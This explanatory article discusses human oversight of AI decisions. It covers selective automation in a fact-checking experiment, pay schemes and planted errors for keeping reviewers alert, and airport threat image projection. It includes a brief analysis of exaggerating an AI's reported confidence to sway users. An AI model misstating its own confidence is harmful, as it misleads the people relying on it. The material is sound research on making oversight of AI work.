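People might do this because they underrate the AI or overrate themselves. To separate the two explanations, the researchers used the answers participants gave without AI assessments to work out how informative their own evidence was. They then compared how participants combined that evidence with the AI's against Bayes' rule, the correct formula for updating a probability. In a simple version of their model, participants gave the AI's evidence 0.8 times its proper weight and their own 1.6 times.

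Suppose a statement is equally likely to be true or false at the outset. The AI's evidence favours "true" by 4 to 1, and the person's search favours "false" by 3 to 1. Without the weights, the combined evidence favours "true" by 4 to 3. But the weights apply to the logarithms of the odds, so they reduce the AI's 4 to 1 to about 3 to 1 and raise the person's 3 to 1 to nearly 6 to 1, and the person answers "false".

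Participants' answers show the same overconfidence. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that curing the overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while curing the neglect of the AI would raise it by only 0.1. (An earlier study of radiologists, with two of the same authors, found the opposite pattern.)

The classifier was right 75.3% of the time, compared with 73.3% for participants who saw the same AI assessments. Dividing this gap by the participants' error rate, using unrounded figures, shows that at least 7.7% of their wrong classifications came from errors in updating their beliefs. The true share could be higher, because people may know things that their slider position doesn't convey.

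If people underreact to the AI, a designer might exaggerate its confidence, for example by reporting 75% as 100%. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that this would appear to raise accuracy to 74.7% without any automation. Once people learned to recognise the exaggeration, accuracy would fall to 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% from honest reporting. Understating how good an AI is, to keep people alert, could also stop working once people caught on.

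### Five ways to divide the work

Before the second stage, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2024) publicly committed to the five arrangements they would test in *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*. The table adds the AI working alone. Each statement the AI decides counts as zero seconds of human time.

| Arrangement | Expected from first stage | Accuracy in second stage | Human seconds per statement |
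|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest and see its assessment | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest without its assessment | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 |
| People decide everything and see one of three AI signals | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 |
| People decide everything and see the full assessment | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 |
| People decide everything without the AI's assessment | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 |
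| AI decides everything | – | 73.3% | 0 |

The predictions were all within 1.6 points of the results. The largest error was for people working without the AI's assessment. They did better than predicted, probably because the cases the AI was confident about were easier for them too.

The usual form of human oversight, in which people decide every case with the AI's help, did no better here than the AI alone. For 1,000 statements, it took about 12 hours of human work and produced ten fewer correct answers than the AI alone. Selective automation, in which the AI decides the cases where its confidence is high and people decide the rest, took about five and a half hours and produced 16 more than the AI alone. It let people decide cases where they were more accurate than the AI and kept them from overruling it where it was usually right.

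Showing people the AI's assessment of the remaining cases added only 0.2 points, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.44), because V is nearly flat over that range. People were right about 67% of the time when the AI's assessment was 33%, and about 69% of the time when it was 69%. When they knew only the average for the whole group, they were right about 64% of the time. Even if every remaining statement lay at one end of the range or the other, telling people which end would raise their accuracy on those statements by only about 4 points. Most of the gain from an AI's assessment comes in cases where the AI is confident, and the AI already handles those cases itself.

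Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) got a similar result in *Human-AI Complementarity* with a different set of claims, 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. Their AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time on its own. On the 15% of sentences where its confidence was lowest, it was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of online raters was right 71.3%. Giving those sentences to the raters raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

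Accuracy reached 91.3% when raters also saw the AI's search results and the quotations it had picked out. Showing its verdict along with its reasoning or confidence didn't help overall, because raters tended to accept the verdict even when it was wrong. So it may be worth showing people evidence even when a verdict alone doesn't help them. But the 91.3% probably overstates how much the evidence helped, since it comes from a later round that was open to raters who had already practised. In a final round, where raters had practised even more, the evidence made no significant difference, and showing the evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence together made raters less accurate.

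In other settings, it may be better to hide the AI's output from people some of the time. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) reports that, on benchmark datasets, showing people supporting information only in selected cases beats both always showing it and never showing it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* predicts that whether people should see the AI's output depends on how much of its information they already have. When the overlap is moderate, a weak AI makes people's decisions worse because they count the shared evidence twice, so they should see its output only once it is good enough. When the overlap is high, they should decide alone until the AI is good enough to replace them.

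### With a much better AI

GPT-4o was wrong about a quarter of the time, and newer models are wrong much less often. Because V describes people, not the AI, Agarwal and colleagues could estimate the effect of a better model without another experiment. They gave 5,000 of the statements to GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model in mid-2026, and combined its assessments with the curve from the first stage.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
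|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything and see its assessment | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Selective automation, with the assessment shown | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of cases that go to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

Under selective automation with Sol, people would still judge 139 of every 1,000 statements, but this would produce only three or four more correct answers than letting the AI decide everything. On most of those 139, people would be only slightly more accurate than the AI. Having people decide everything would now be clearly harmful, losing 34 correct answers per 1,000. The main reason is that a better AI gives people more correct answers to overrule, not that people try less hard.

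Even the small remaining gain is doubtful. The estimate assumes that people would do as well on statements that are hard for Sol as they did on statements that were hard for GPT-4o. But a claim that Sol can't settle with a web search is probably also hard for someone with a Google link and 45 seconds. The researchers also examined 20 statements on which Sol's answer differed from the database used as the answer key, and found the database wrong or ambiguous in 12. A gain of three or four answers per 1,000 is far too small to trust when the answer key is this unreliable.

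### What the result depends on

Selective automation needs an AI whose confidence matches its accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues could calibrate theirs because they had thousands of statements with known answers. A bank facing a new kind of fraud has no such answers, and its AI may be confidently wrong about the cases that have changed. Nobody would notice, because people never see the cases where the AI is confident. Even a perfectly calibrated AI is wrong on one in 20 of the cases it puts at 95%, and selective automation lets all of those errors through.

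The experiment also counted every error equally. In medicine, missing a disease is often worse than a false alarm. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that withholding an AI's doubtful predictions from clinicians reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives, where a clinician misses something that is there. A designer who cares more about misses than false alarms would need a different V, which might not be convex.

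The participants were amateurs with little at stake. When the AI gave a statement a 50% chance of being true, they spent most of a minute checking it, which raised the chance of a correct answer by about 12 percentage points and was worth 4 cents in bonus (ignoring the lottery). Professionals might bring better information to the task and have more to lose by neglecting it. An hour of fact-checking also can't show whether people try less hard over months.

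### Why the recruiter study pointed the other way

Effort fell by similar amounts in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment and in Dell'Acqua's. The fact-checkers' effort fell by 8%. Recruiters who had a good AI put in about 7% less effort than recruiters who had no AI, a difference that could have been chance. Agarwal and colleagues contrast their modest fall with a reduction of nearly 40% in Dell'Acqua's experiment, but that figure compares recruiters who had a good AI with recruiters who had a bad one.

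They may not disagree about accuracy either. The recruiters' one-point difference in correct decisions could easily have been chance, and in both experiments people threw away good advice. The conflict is instead between Dell'Acqua's model and the fact-checkers' V. With an investigation cost of 0.1, people in his model are right 100% of the time when the AI's assessment is between 10% and 90%, but only 95% of the time when it is 95%, because they then stop investigating. They can therefore be more accurate when the AI is unsure, so hiding a confident assessment can improve decisions. The fact-checkers were least accurate when the AI was unsure. Even with Google available, they got only 62% of the toss-up statements right, so there wasn't much good work for a confident AI to displace.

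The information people received also differed. Fact-checkers could relax on the easy cases and keep working on the hard ones, while recruiters who relaxed didn't know where the errors were. Fact-checkers also got feedback throughout the task, while recruiters got it only during practice. Either difference could make easing off less harmful, but no experiment has varied each separately on the same task. The fact-checking experiment also gave people numbers, which largely avoids the wording problem Collins raised.

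## Paying reviewers to catch errors that almost never occur

When reviewers try less hard, their employer can offer them more money for good work. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that the amount needed rises steeply as the machine improves, because a reviewer who almost never finds a mistake gains little by looking for one. In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon says the price of motivating inspection "can get quite high, especially as AI gets even better". Bastani and Cachon call this the *human-AI contracting paradox*.

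### What it costs to pay for correct outputs

Yin and colleagues work out the price for a reviewer who goes last. Suppose the employer pays R for each correct output. A missed error then costs the reviewer R, so the condition from the human-last benchmark becomes p·R·q′(e) = c′(e), and the employer has to offer

R = c′(e) / (p·q′(e)).

Let q(e) = e and c(e) = ½e² dollars, and suppose the employer wants an effort of 0.5. At that level the reviewer catches half of the machine's errors, and the effort costs them 12.5 cents per task. The required bonus is 0.5/p dollars.

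| Machine's error rate | Bonus per correct output | Expected pay per task | Errors caught per 1,000 tasks | Pay per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5 | $4.75 | 50 | $95 |
| 1% | $50 | $49.75 | 5 | $9,950 |
| 0.1% | $500 | $499.75 | 0.5 | $999,500 |

Yin and colleagues prove that this happens under any linear pay for accuracy. If the worker is risk-neutral, the expected payment needed to sustain a given effort is at least C/p, where C depends on the effort. Random spot checks don't lower the expected payment, because an employer who checks one output in ten has to offer ten times the bonus.

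Almost all of this money is for outputs that the machine got right by itself. In the last row, those outputs account for $499.50 of the $499.75, and catching errors accounts for the other 25 cents. The reviewer would collect the $499.50 without reading anything.

Cachon recommends making inspection faster or easier, and the formula partly supports this. A tool that halves the effort of checking also halves the bonus, but the bonus returns to its original size if the error rate then halves.

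### Three responses

According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, a firm in this position may delay or limit adopting AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. All three can be rational. We can keep the same effort costs and suppose that each error in the final output costs the firm $1,000 and that doing the task by hand costs $15.

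| Method | Cheapest arrangement for the firm | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| No machine | Work by hand | $15 |
| Machine errs 10% of the time | Pay for full checking | $10 |
| Machine errs 5% of the time | Pay for full checking | $20 |
| Machine errs 3% of the time | No checking | $30 |
| Machine errs 1% of the time | No checking | $10 |
| Machine errs 0.1% of the time | No checking | $1 |

A firm that already uses the 10% machine should refuse the 5% machine even if it's free. A firm that works by hand should refuse it too, and wait for something much better. With the 3% machine, the firm stops checking altogether. The problem is worst for machines of middling quality, and it disappears once the machine is good enough to work alone.

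Most of the $20 in the third row is a transfer to the reviewer, since full checking costs the reviewer only 50 cents of effort. The waste comes with the 3% machine, where the firm accepts $30 of losses per task because preventing them would mean paying a reviewer $33 for 50 cents' worth of effort.

The example also leaves out the value of the time a reviewer saves by checking less. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model a worker with limited capacity who can spend saved effort on more projects. Total output rises as the AI improves if the worker judges its capability correctly. If the worker overrates the AI, effort per project falls too far, and a better AI can reduce total output. A firm with that problem should first tell its workers how good the AI is, and only then consider buying a worse one.

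### Cleverer pay rules

Yin and colleagues also consider every other pay rule that depends only on which outputs are correct, including prizes for high overall accuracy and bonuses for agreeing with other reviewers. They conclude that the expected payment still grows without limit as p approaches zero, but for a risk-neutral worker the lower bound on its growth is now only log(1/p).

To see where the logarithm comes from, let w(x) be the expected payment when each output has probability x of being correct. A little more effort raises x by p·q′(e), so the reviewer reaches the target effort only if p·q′(e)·w′(x) is at least c′(e). In the example, this means w′(x) ≥ 0.5/p. At an effort of 0.5, x equals 1 − p/2, so the condition becomes

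w′(x) ≥ 0.25 / (1 − x).

Pay has to rise increasingly steeply as accuracy approaches 100%. Adding up the slope from x = 0.5, where the machine is always wrong, gives a minimum payment of 0.25·ln(1/p) dollars at error rate p. That is 58 cents at a 10% error rate, $1.15 at 1%, $1.73 at 0.1%, and only $5.18 at one error in a billion tasks. A practical rule might cost more than these minimums, but they grow too slowly to be described as a collapse.

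The proof also requires a single pay rule to sustain effort at every error rate. An employer who knows the error rate can do better by pooling tasks. With a machine that errs 0.1% of the time, the employer could pay $824 for each batch of 1,000 tasks that has no errors left after review. A reviewer with an effort of 0.5 lets through half an error per batch on average and earns the bonus about 61% of the time. The expected payment is therefore about $500 per batch, or 50 cents per task.

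Missing an error costs the reviewer about $500 on average under either scheme, but the employer now puts up that money once per 1,000 tasks instead of once per task. If each batch has 1/p tasks, the cost stays at about 50 cents per task however good the machine becomes.

Batch bonuses have their own problems. The employer has to find out whether all 1,000 outputs are right, which is the job it hired the reviewer to do. A reviewer who realises on the third task that they let an error through has no reason to check the remaining 997. Even reviewers who do exactly what the employer wants miss the bonus 39% of the time.

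### Fines and bounties

The collapse under linear pay also depends on limited liability, which Yin and colleagues assume. Suppose the machine errs 0.1% of the time and the employer can fine the reviewer $500 for each missed error. This fine gives the reviewer the same incentive as a $500 bonus for each correct output, because the gap between success and failure is $500 in both cases. But at an effort of 0.5, the reviewer misses only one error per 2,000 tasks, so the expected fine is 25 cents per task.

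A salary of 37.5 cents per task would cover the fines and the reviewer's effort. The employer gets the fines back, so its net cost is 12.5 cents per task, which equals the reviewer's cost of effort.

Few people would accept this contract. Someone who reviews 2,000 outputs a month would earn $750 in salary and pay one $500 fine on average. In about 26% of months they would miss two or more errors and owe more than they had earned, despite working as carefully as the employer asked. (Courts can impose penalties that employers can't, as the safety driver in the Tempe test-car crash discovered.)

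A bounty avoids the problem without fines. The employer pays $500 each time the reviewer corrects a machine error and nothing otherwise. The incentive is again 500 × 0.1% × q′(e), so effort is 0.5, and the expected payment is 25 cents per task. Yin and colleagues' impossibility results don't rule this out, because they cover only pay that depends solely on whether the final output is correct, and a bounty also depends on what the machine proposed. The employer usually has a record of that, and it needs to verify only the outputs that the reviewer changed.

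But the employer has to know the error rate to set the bounty, and must raise the bounty whenever the machine improves. A reviewer would also earn it only once per 2,000 tasks, and after a few weeks without a payment might reasonably conclude there was nothing to find. Anyone who could influence the machine's output would have a reason to sabotage it.

### Planted errors

Yin and colleagues propose creating errors for the reviewer to find. On a random fraction ρ of tasks, the employer deliberately replaces the machine's output with a wrong one. The employer knows the right answer to these tasks and pays a bonus b each time the reviewer gives it. The reviewer knows ρ and b but not which tasks contain planted errors, and so chooses effort to satisfy

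ρ·μ(b)·q′(e) = c′(e),

where μ(b) is what the bonus is worth to the reviewer. For a risk-neutral reviewer, μ(b) is simply b. The machine's error rate doesn't appear in the condition at all.

If 5% of tasks contain a planted error and catching one pays $10, the left side and effort are both 0.5. The expected payment is 5% × 0.5 × $10, or 25 cents per task, whatever the machine's error rate. This costs the same as the bounty, but the reviewer now earns $10 about every 40 tasks instead of $500 every 2,000.

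In the example where each error costs the firm $1,000, bonuses for catching planted errors would bring the cost down to $1 per task for every machine with an error rate from 1% to 10%, and to 75 cents for the 0.1% machine. These figures leave out the cost of making the planted errors. The firm would then have no reason to refuse a better machine. Choosing a less reliable AI is a clumsy way of planting errors, because the firm doesn't know where the extra errors are and some of them do damage.

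However, planting errors doesn't make checking more valuable. At 25 cents per task, each real error caught costs $5 when the machine errs 10% of the time, $50 at 1% and $500 at 0.1%. If a missed error does only $100 of damage, a firm whose machine errs 0.1% of the time should let its reviewers try less hard.

Planted errors also differ from "gold questions", the test questions with known answers that crowdsourcing platforms already use, because nobody makes the machine get gold questions wrong. If the machine answers one correctly, a reviewer can pass by accepting its answer. Yin and colleagues therefore treat gold questions as a form of ordinary pay for accuracy, with the same weakness.

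The scheme was tested in simulations based on a political survey and a protein dataset, with no human reviewers. To reach equally precise estimates, it needed about 80% less money than the alternatives for the survey and about 70% less for the proteins. The simulated reviewers followed the formula above, so the savings depend on real reviewers responding to bonuses in roughly the same way. The scheme still did better than the alternatives when simulated reviewers put in only 25% to 75% of the predicted effort.

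### Can reviewers recognise planted errors?

A reviewer who can spot planted errors at a glance will collect the bonuses and ignore everything else. Yin and colleagues show that effort depends on how likely the reviewer thinks it is that an ordinary-looking task contains a planted error. If the reviewer puts this at 4% instead of 5%, effort in the example falls from 0.5 to 0.4. At 1% it falls to 0.1, and at zero the reviewer doesn't check at all.

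They suggest two ways to make planted errors hard to recognise. The employer can reuse the machine's real mistakes that somebody later corrected. These look natural, but a good machine makes few of them. Or the employer can alter correct outputs, which is easy to do in bulk but may produce errors unlike the machine's own.

Experience with gold questions suggests that workers learn to recognise tests. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) warns that workers flag questions that come up repeatedly, and *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) notes that they can collude. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) describes a study of crowd workers who judged whether descriptions matched images. The researchers put three checks in each set of 58 questions, close to the 5% in the example, and made 11,290 different checks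 so that nobody could memorise them.

Many of those checks were obvious. One paired "A very tall sailboat" with a picture of a woman in a white dress. A check like that can catch a reviewer who isn't looking, but it won't show whether a reviewer would notice a subtle mistake. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) similarly notes that workers can easily pass simple attention checks while doing the real task badly.

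This matters more as the machine improves. If it errs 0.1% of the time and 5% of tasks carry a planted error, about 98% of the errors in front of the reviewer are planted. Reviewers will get good at finding whatever the employer plants. If the employer plants wrong dates in contracts, but the machine's own rare mistake is to leave out a clause, reviewers may check the dates carefully and not notice that a clause is missing. Yin and colleagues think this mismatch between planted and real errors matters less in work such as proofreading, where reading carefully is most of the effort and fixing a mistake is easy.

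### When a planted error escapes

At an effort of 0.5, reviewers miss half of the planted errors, or 25 per 1,000 tasks. If the machine errs on 0.1% of tasks, they miss only about 0.5 real errors per 1,000. The employer therefore has to remove the planted errors before anyone acts on them. If it fails to remove even one in 50 of the planted errors that reviewers missed, the number of errors in the final output roughly doubles.

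Planted errors are easy to remove in data labelling, because the employer can throw away the labels from planted tasks. At an airport, a planted threat image exists only on a screen, so missing it doesn't let a weapon onto a plane. Removal is harder where approval has an immediate effect, such as releasing a payment or sending a prescription to a pharmacy. The employer then needs a system that reliably stops planted errors from taking effect after a reviewer approves them, and a software fault in that system could send the errors to customers.

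Planted errors might also make reviewers too suspicious. In the model, reviewers never spoil a correct output, but the recruiters and fact-checkers in earlier experiments often overruled good advice. With a 0.1% error rate and an effort of 0.5, reviewing corrects one output in 2,000. If reviewers also wrongly change one correct output in 2,000, that cancels the benefit. They may well do so if 5% of the outputs they see are wrong and there is no penalty for changing a correct one. An employer could reduce the bonus for each wrong change, at least on tasks where it knows the answer.

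### Bonuses for deciding independently

*When Thinking Pays Off* proposes paying people a bonus when they reach a correct decision without accepting the AI's answer. If a person needs a payment of λ to make up for the effort of thinking, and is right with probability P(human right), a bonus of λ/P(human right) exactly covers that effort on average. The person then accepts the AI's answer only when the AI is at least as likely to be right as they are. If λ is 10 and the person is right 90% of the time, the bonus is about 11.

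The researchers tested this on 180 people recruited through Prolific, with 60 in each of three groups. Participants had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted images into 16 categories. For each image, they saw the AI's label and its confidence, and either accepted the label or clicked through to choose one themselves. The researchers picked the images so that the AI was right on half of them, including ten that people usually find hard, and wrong on the rest, including ten that people usually get right.

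| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus only where the AI is unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for a correct answer | 6p | 3p | 3p |
| Extra if the person chose it independently | – | 3p | 6p when AI confidence is below 50% |
| Accepted the AI's label | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy on completed images | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| Correct answers (completed × accuracy) | 16.3 | 17.0 | 15.4 |

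The bonuses clearly changed which button people clicked but had much less effect on accuracy. The targeted bonus raised accuracy by one percentage point, but participants who were offered it completed fewer images, so they ended up with about one fewer correct answer than the group without a bonus.

The paper reports a highly significant gain in accuracy (t = 5.04). But the difference is only 0.09 standard deviations, which with 60 people per group should give a t-value of about 0.5, so the gain could easily be due to chance. Counting every participant a hundred times would produce roughly the reported value, and the paper's method of weighting participants may have done this by mistake. The fall in acceptance of the AI's label is more than one standard deviation, so it would still be significant with a correctly calculated t-value.

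Participants who clicked the button for an independent answer didn't always think independently. The next screen hid the AI's label, but they had just seen it and could enter it from memory. When every image carried a bonus, participants clicked the button and then gave the AI's label 45% of the time, compared with 17% without a bonus. Some may have agreed with the AI, but others wrote that they did it for the money.

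The results for the ten images that the AI got right and people find hard suggest the same thing. The group with the targeted bonus accepted the AI's label on 52% of these images, compared with 73% in the group without a bonus, yet its accuracy was higher, at 87% compared with 81%. This means its "independent" answers were right about 73% of the time, compared with about 30% in the group without a bonus. It's more likely that people copied the AI's label than that an extra 6p made them so much better at judging the images.

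The targeted bonus looks more promising on the ten images that the AI got wrong. Accuracy on these rose from 50% to 57%, mostly because people accepted fewer wrong labels, but the groups are so small that this could also be chance. A bonus for catching the AI's errors would reward people for rejecting wrong labels without paying them to copy correct ones.

### Do people respond to the money?

The calculations above assume that reviewers care only about pay and effort. The fact-checkers in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment spent most of a minute on checks that earned them about 4 cents, so people sometimes check far more than their pay justifies. An employer may therefore need to pay much less than the formulas imply.

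Higher pay may also improve accuracy less than they imply. Jain and colleagues offered some of their raters a bonus for accuracy and found no overall improvement, with or without AI assistance. Unassisted raters did score higher with the bonus on sentences the AI had got wrong (67.1% versus 61.4%). An overseer is most useful in those cases, but the difference is only just significant (p = 0.049) and was one of several comparisons.

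Many experiments can't help settle this because they don't reward accuracy. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) reviewed 88 papers on human-AI decisions and found that 41 mentioned only a flat payment for taking part.

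## Airport screeners and planted threat images

Airports already plant errors for their screeners to find, using software that inserts pictures of guns and bombs into X-ray images of real luggage and records whether the screener notices. Yin and colleagues tested their planted-error scheme only on simulated reviewers, so airports offer a chance to see how real people respond. The main alternative to the incentive explanation, which also comes from research on screening, is that people miss rare things even when they are trying to find them.

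### The rare-target effect

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that somewhat resembled baggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in 10 did, and 30% when one in 100 did.

*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent, 2023) cites studies in which expert mammographers and newly trained US airport screeners also missed more targets when targets were rare. But *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) cites a large radiology study that found no significant effect of rarity. It also notes that radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, while volunteers in search experiments spend a few seconds on each image.

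### Three ways to miss a gun

Suppose a screener gets an impression of how suspicious each bag looks. Harmless bags average 0 and bags with a gun average 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the screener orders a search whenever the impression exceeds 1.5, they will miss about 7% of guns and search about 7% of harmless bags.

The screener's *sensitivity* is the distance between the two averages, and their *threshold* for saying yes is the cut-off of 1.5. Their *quitting time* is how long they look before giving up. A change in any one of these could raise the miss rate to about 30%.

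| What changes | Guns missed | Harmless bags searched |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% | 7% |
| Threshold rises from 1.5 to 2.5 | 31% | 0.6% |
| Sensitivity falls from 3 to 2 | 31% | 7% |
| Screener quits after looking at three quarters of the bag | 30% | 5% |

False alarms therefore help to show what went wrong. Screeners who raise their threshold for flagging a bag will flag very few harmless ones, whereas a drop in their ability to tell threats from harmless items does not reduce false alarms.

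Most of the rare-target effect seems to come from the threshold. Ten of Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers searched for tools under conditions much like those of the 2005 study. As tools became rarer, going from 50% of images to 10% and then 2%, misses rose from 10% to 19% and 31%, and false alarms fell from 0.70% to 0.22% and 0.06%. These averages imply a sensitivity of about 3.7 at all three frequencies. (The last false-alarm rate represents only about six false alarms, so the match is partly luck.)

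*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found the same pattern. Rare targets raised the threshold by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, but did not reliably change sensitivity. The true shift may be smaller, because the largest shifts came from small studies and the researchers could obtain data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons.

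People also stop searching sooner when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that they look at fewer objects. But it's surprisingly hard to fix this by making them search more thoroughly. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) list several failed attempts in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, including forcing people to wait before answering and showing them which parts of the image they hadn't looked at yet.

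Some misses are slips of the finger. Fleck and Mitroff let another ten volunteers press a key to reverse their previous answer. When tools appeared in 2% of images, this group missed 27% of them before corrections and 10% after, so they had noticed many of the tools a moment too late. Even after corrections, misses rose from 4% with common tools to 10% with rare ones. Ten people are too few to rule out a real difference, so Fleck and Mitroff's conclusion that rarity doesn't matter when people can correct themselves is too strong. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe reported in 2009 that people still often miss some kinds of rare target when they can correct their answers.

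### Pay, feedback and bursts of targets

Raising the threshold can be a sensible response to rarity. The threshold that minimises the total cost of errors is

s/2 + ln(K)/s,

where s is sensitivity and K is the odds against a gun, multiplied by the cost of a false alarm relative to the cost of a miss. If one bag in 100 contains a gun and both errors cost the same, K is 99 and the best threshold is about 3.03. The screener should then miss 51% of the guns. If a missed gun is 99 times as costly as a needless search, K is 1 and the best threshold goes back to 1.5.

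A missed gun is far worse for an airport than a needless search. But screeners who feel more pressure from the queue than from the small chance of a gun may set a higher threshold for searching a bag than the airport would want. This would be shirking in the sense used earlier, even if they look closely at every bag. In Scientific American's *Tumors and concealed weapons beware*, Wolfe compares giving up on rare targets to the way a foraging animal keeps looking for berries where it knows there are some and doesn't waste time where there never are any.

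If the threshold responds to the stakes, higher rewards for finding rare targets should lower it. Navalpakkam, Koch and Perona (2009), in *Homo economicus in visual search*, varied how often targets appeared and what people gained or lost by finding or missing them. Larger rewards restored detection of rare targets, and a model in which people maximise their expected reward predicted their behaviour accurately.

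Other results are less encouraging. When Hadjipanayi and colleagues made rare targets worth more than common ones, people missed fewer of the rare ones, but rarity still had a stronger influence than reward. They also cite two studies that contradict Navalpakkam's result. Their own participants searched under a time limit and for a weak reward, points towards entries in a £25 lottery.

Caruso and colleagues found that people's threshold for reporting a target rose more when they learned after every image whether they had been right. This is probably because being told repeatedly that they were correct and nothing was there taught them how rare targets were. In a mammography task that Caruso and colleagues describe, feedback that exaggerated how many cancers people had missed had the opposite effect, making them say yes too readily. Screeners seldom find out whether the bags they passed were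 safe, so experiments with constant feedback may overstate how much rarity affects them.

Wolfe's team tried seven remedies for missed rare targets in 2007, and only inserting a burst of frequent targets with feedback helped, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. It also increased false alarms, as a lower threshold for reporting a target would. The team later gave newly trained screeners several sets of bags with few banned items, then one set with many, then another with few. The screeners did better in the set with many, and the improvement carried over to the final set, Hopkin reports in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*.

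### Long watches and reliable machines

People also get worse at spotting rare events the longer they watch for them. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it occasionally jumped twice as far as usual. They missed noticeably more of these jumps after the first half-hour. Psychologists call this the *vigilance decrement*, and a developer who approves an AI's commands all afternoon might show something similar.

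People often miss threats that appear rarely during a long watch. In simulated video surveillance described in FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013), people who were shown only two threats in two hours missed about 45% of them.

Some of the decline in performance over a watch may come from learning how rare the signals are. Colquhoun and Baddeley reported in 1964 that performance in the real task declined more among people who had practised with frequent signals than among those who had practised with rare ones. The first group expected too many signals at first and presumably corrected their expectations.

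That can't explain every miss. People searching for a letter T among Ls reliably miss 5% to 10% of the Ts, even though the Ts are clearly visible. Wolfe and Choi (2025), in *Error-prone states in visual search*, cite evidence that missing a T once barely predicts whether the same person will miss it when shown the same display again, so the misses aren't due to some displays being harder than others. Their own work suggests that errors come in clusters, as they would if attention lapsed for a while and then recovered.

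However, missing a machine's failure doesn't show that someone was inattentive. In *Attention and complacency* (2000), Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argue that an operator is complacent only if they check a machine less often than they should. Someone with several things to watch should look at a very reliable machine only rarely, and even someone who follows the best schedule will miss some failures while looking elsewhere. To prove complacency, an experimenter therefore has to work out the best schedule and compare it with what the operator did.

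For example, suppose each look at a machine costs $1 of the operator's time, and each hour that a failure goes unnoticed costs $100. Looking every T hours costs 1/T dollars per hour. A failure goes unnoticed for T/2 hours on average, so if the machine fails λ times per hour, unnoticed failures cost another 100 × λ × T/2 dollars per hour. The total is lowest when T = √(2/(100λ)).

| Average time between failures | Best interval between looks | Average time a failure goes unnoticed | Total cost per hour |
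|---|---|---|---|
| 50 hours | 1 hour | 30 minutes | $2.00 |
| 5,000 hours | 10 hours | 5 hours | $0.20 |

The operator of the better machine was right not to look every hour, because doing so would have cost about five times as much. But an investigator who found that the operator had ignored a failure for five hours might well call them complacent.

This argument applies less directly to screeners, who must look at every bag but can still choose how much of each image to inspect.

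### Threat image projection

The airport system is called *threat image projection*, or TIP. The software occasionally takes an X-ray image of a weapon or explosive from a library and superimposes it on the X-ray of a passenger's bag. Some versions show an entire fictional bag instead.

If the screener flags the image, the software immediately shows a message that the threat was fictional, and the screener checks the bag again without it for a real threat. If the screener passes the image, the software shows a message that they missed a test. Airports use the scores to train and monitor individual screeners. Becker and colleagues report that US screeners who score below a set standard in a month must attend remedial training, so missing these images can have consequences for them.

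TIP might improve detection even without such consequences, by making threats seem more common. Becker and colleagues tested this idea with students who got course credit for taking part. In one experiment, 102 students searched for a T among Ls, and 25 of the 250 ordinary displays contained one. Half the students also saw 50 planted Ts, which the software circled after each answer. These students found more of the ordinary Ts, with almost no false alarms. They also took longer before deciding that a display had no T, which suggests more thorough searching.

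Another experiment used an eye tracker and two targets, T and O, one of which made up 80% of those planted. Students found 75.6% of ordinary targets with planting and 68.0% without it. This time they looked at about the same number of shapes before giving up, but they looked earlier at those that resembled the target planted most often. They never looked at 12.5% of targets, compared with 17.8% without planting.

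But when Becker and colleagues planted only one of the two letters, students found more of that letter and no more of the other. A TIP library full of pistols might therefore do little to help screeners detect an unusual bomb. Mitroff and Biggs found a similar problem when they analysed millions of simulated bags from a phone game called Airport Scanner for *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* (2014). Players found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

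Planting images also takes staff time that could be used in other ways. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases into a simulated breast-screening task didn't improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan. Becker and colleagues planted enough targets to raise the share of displays containing one from 10% to 25%. An airport that did this would constantly interrupt the queue.

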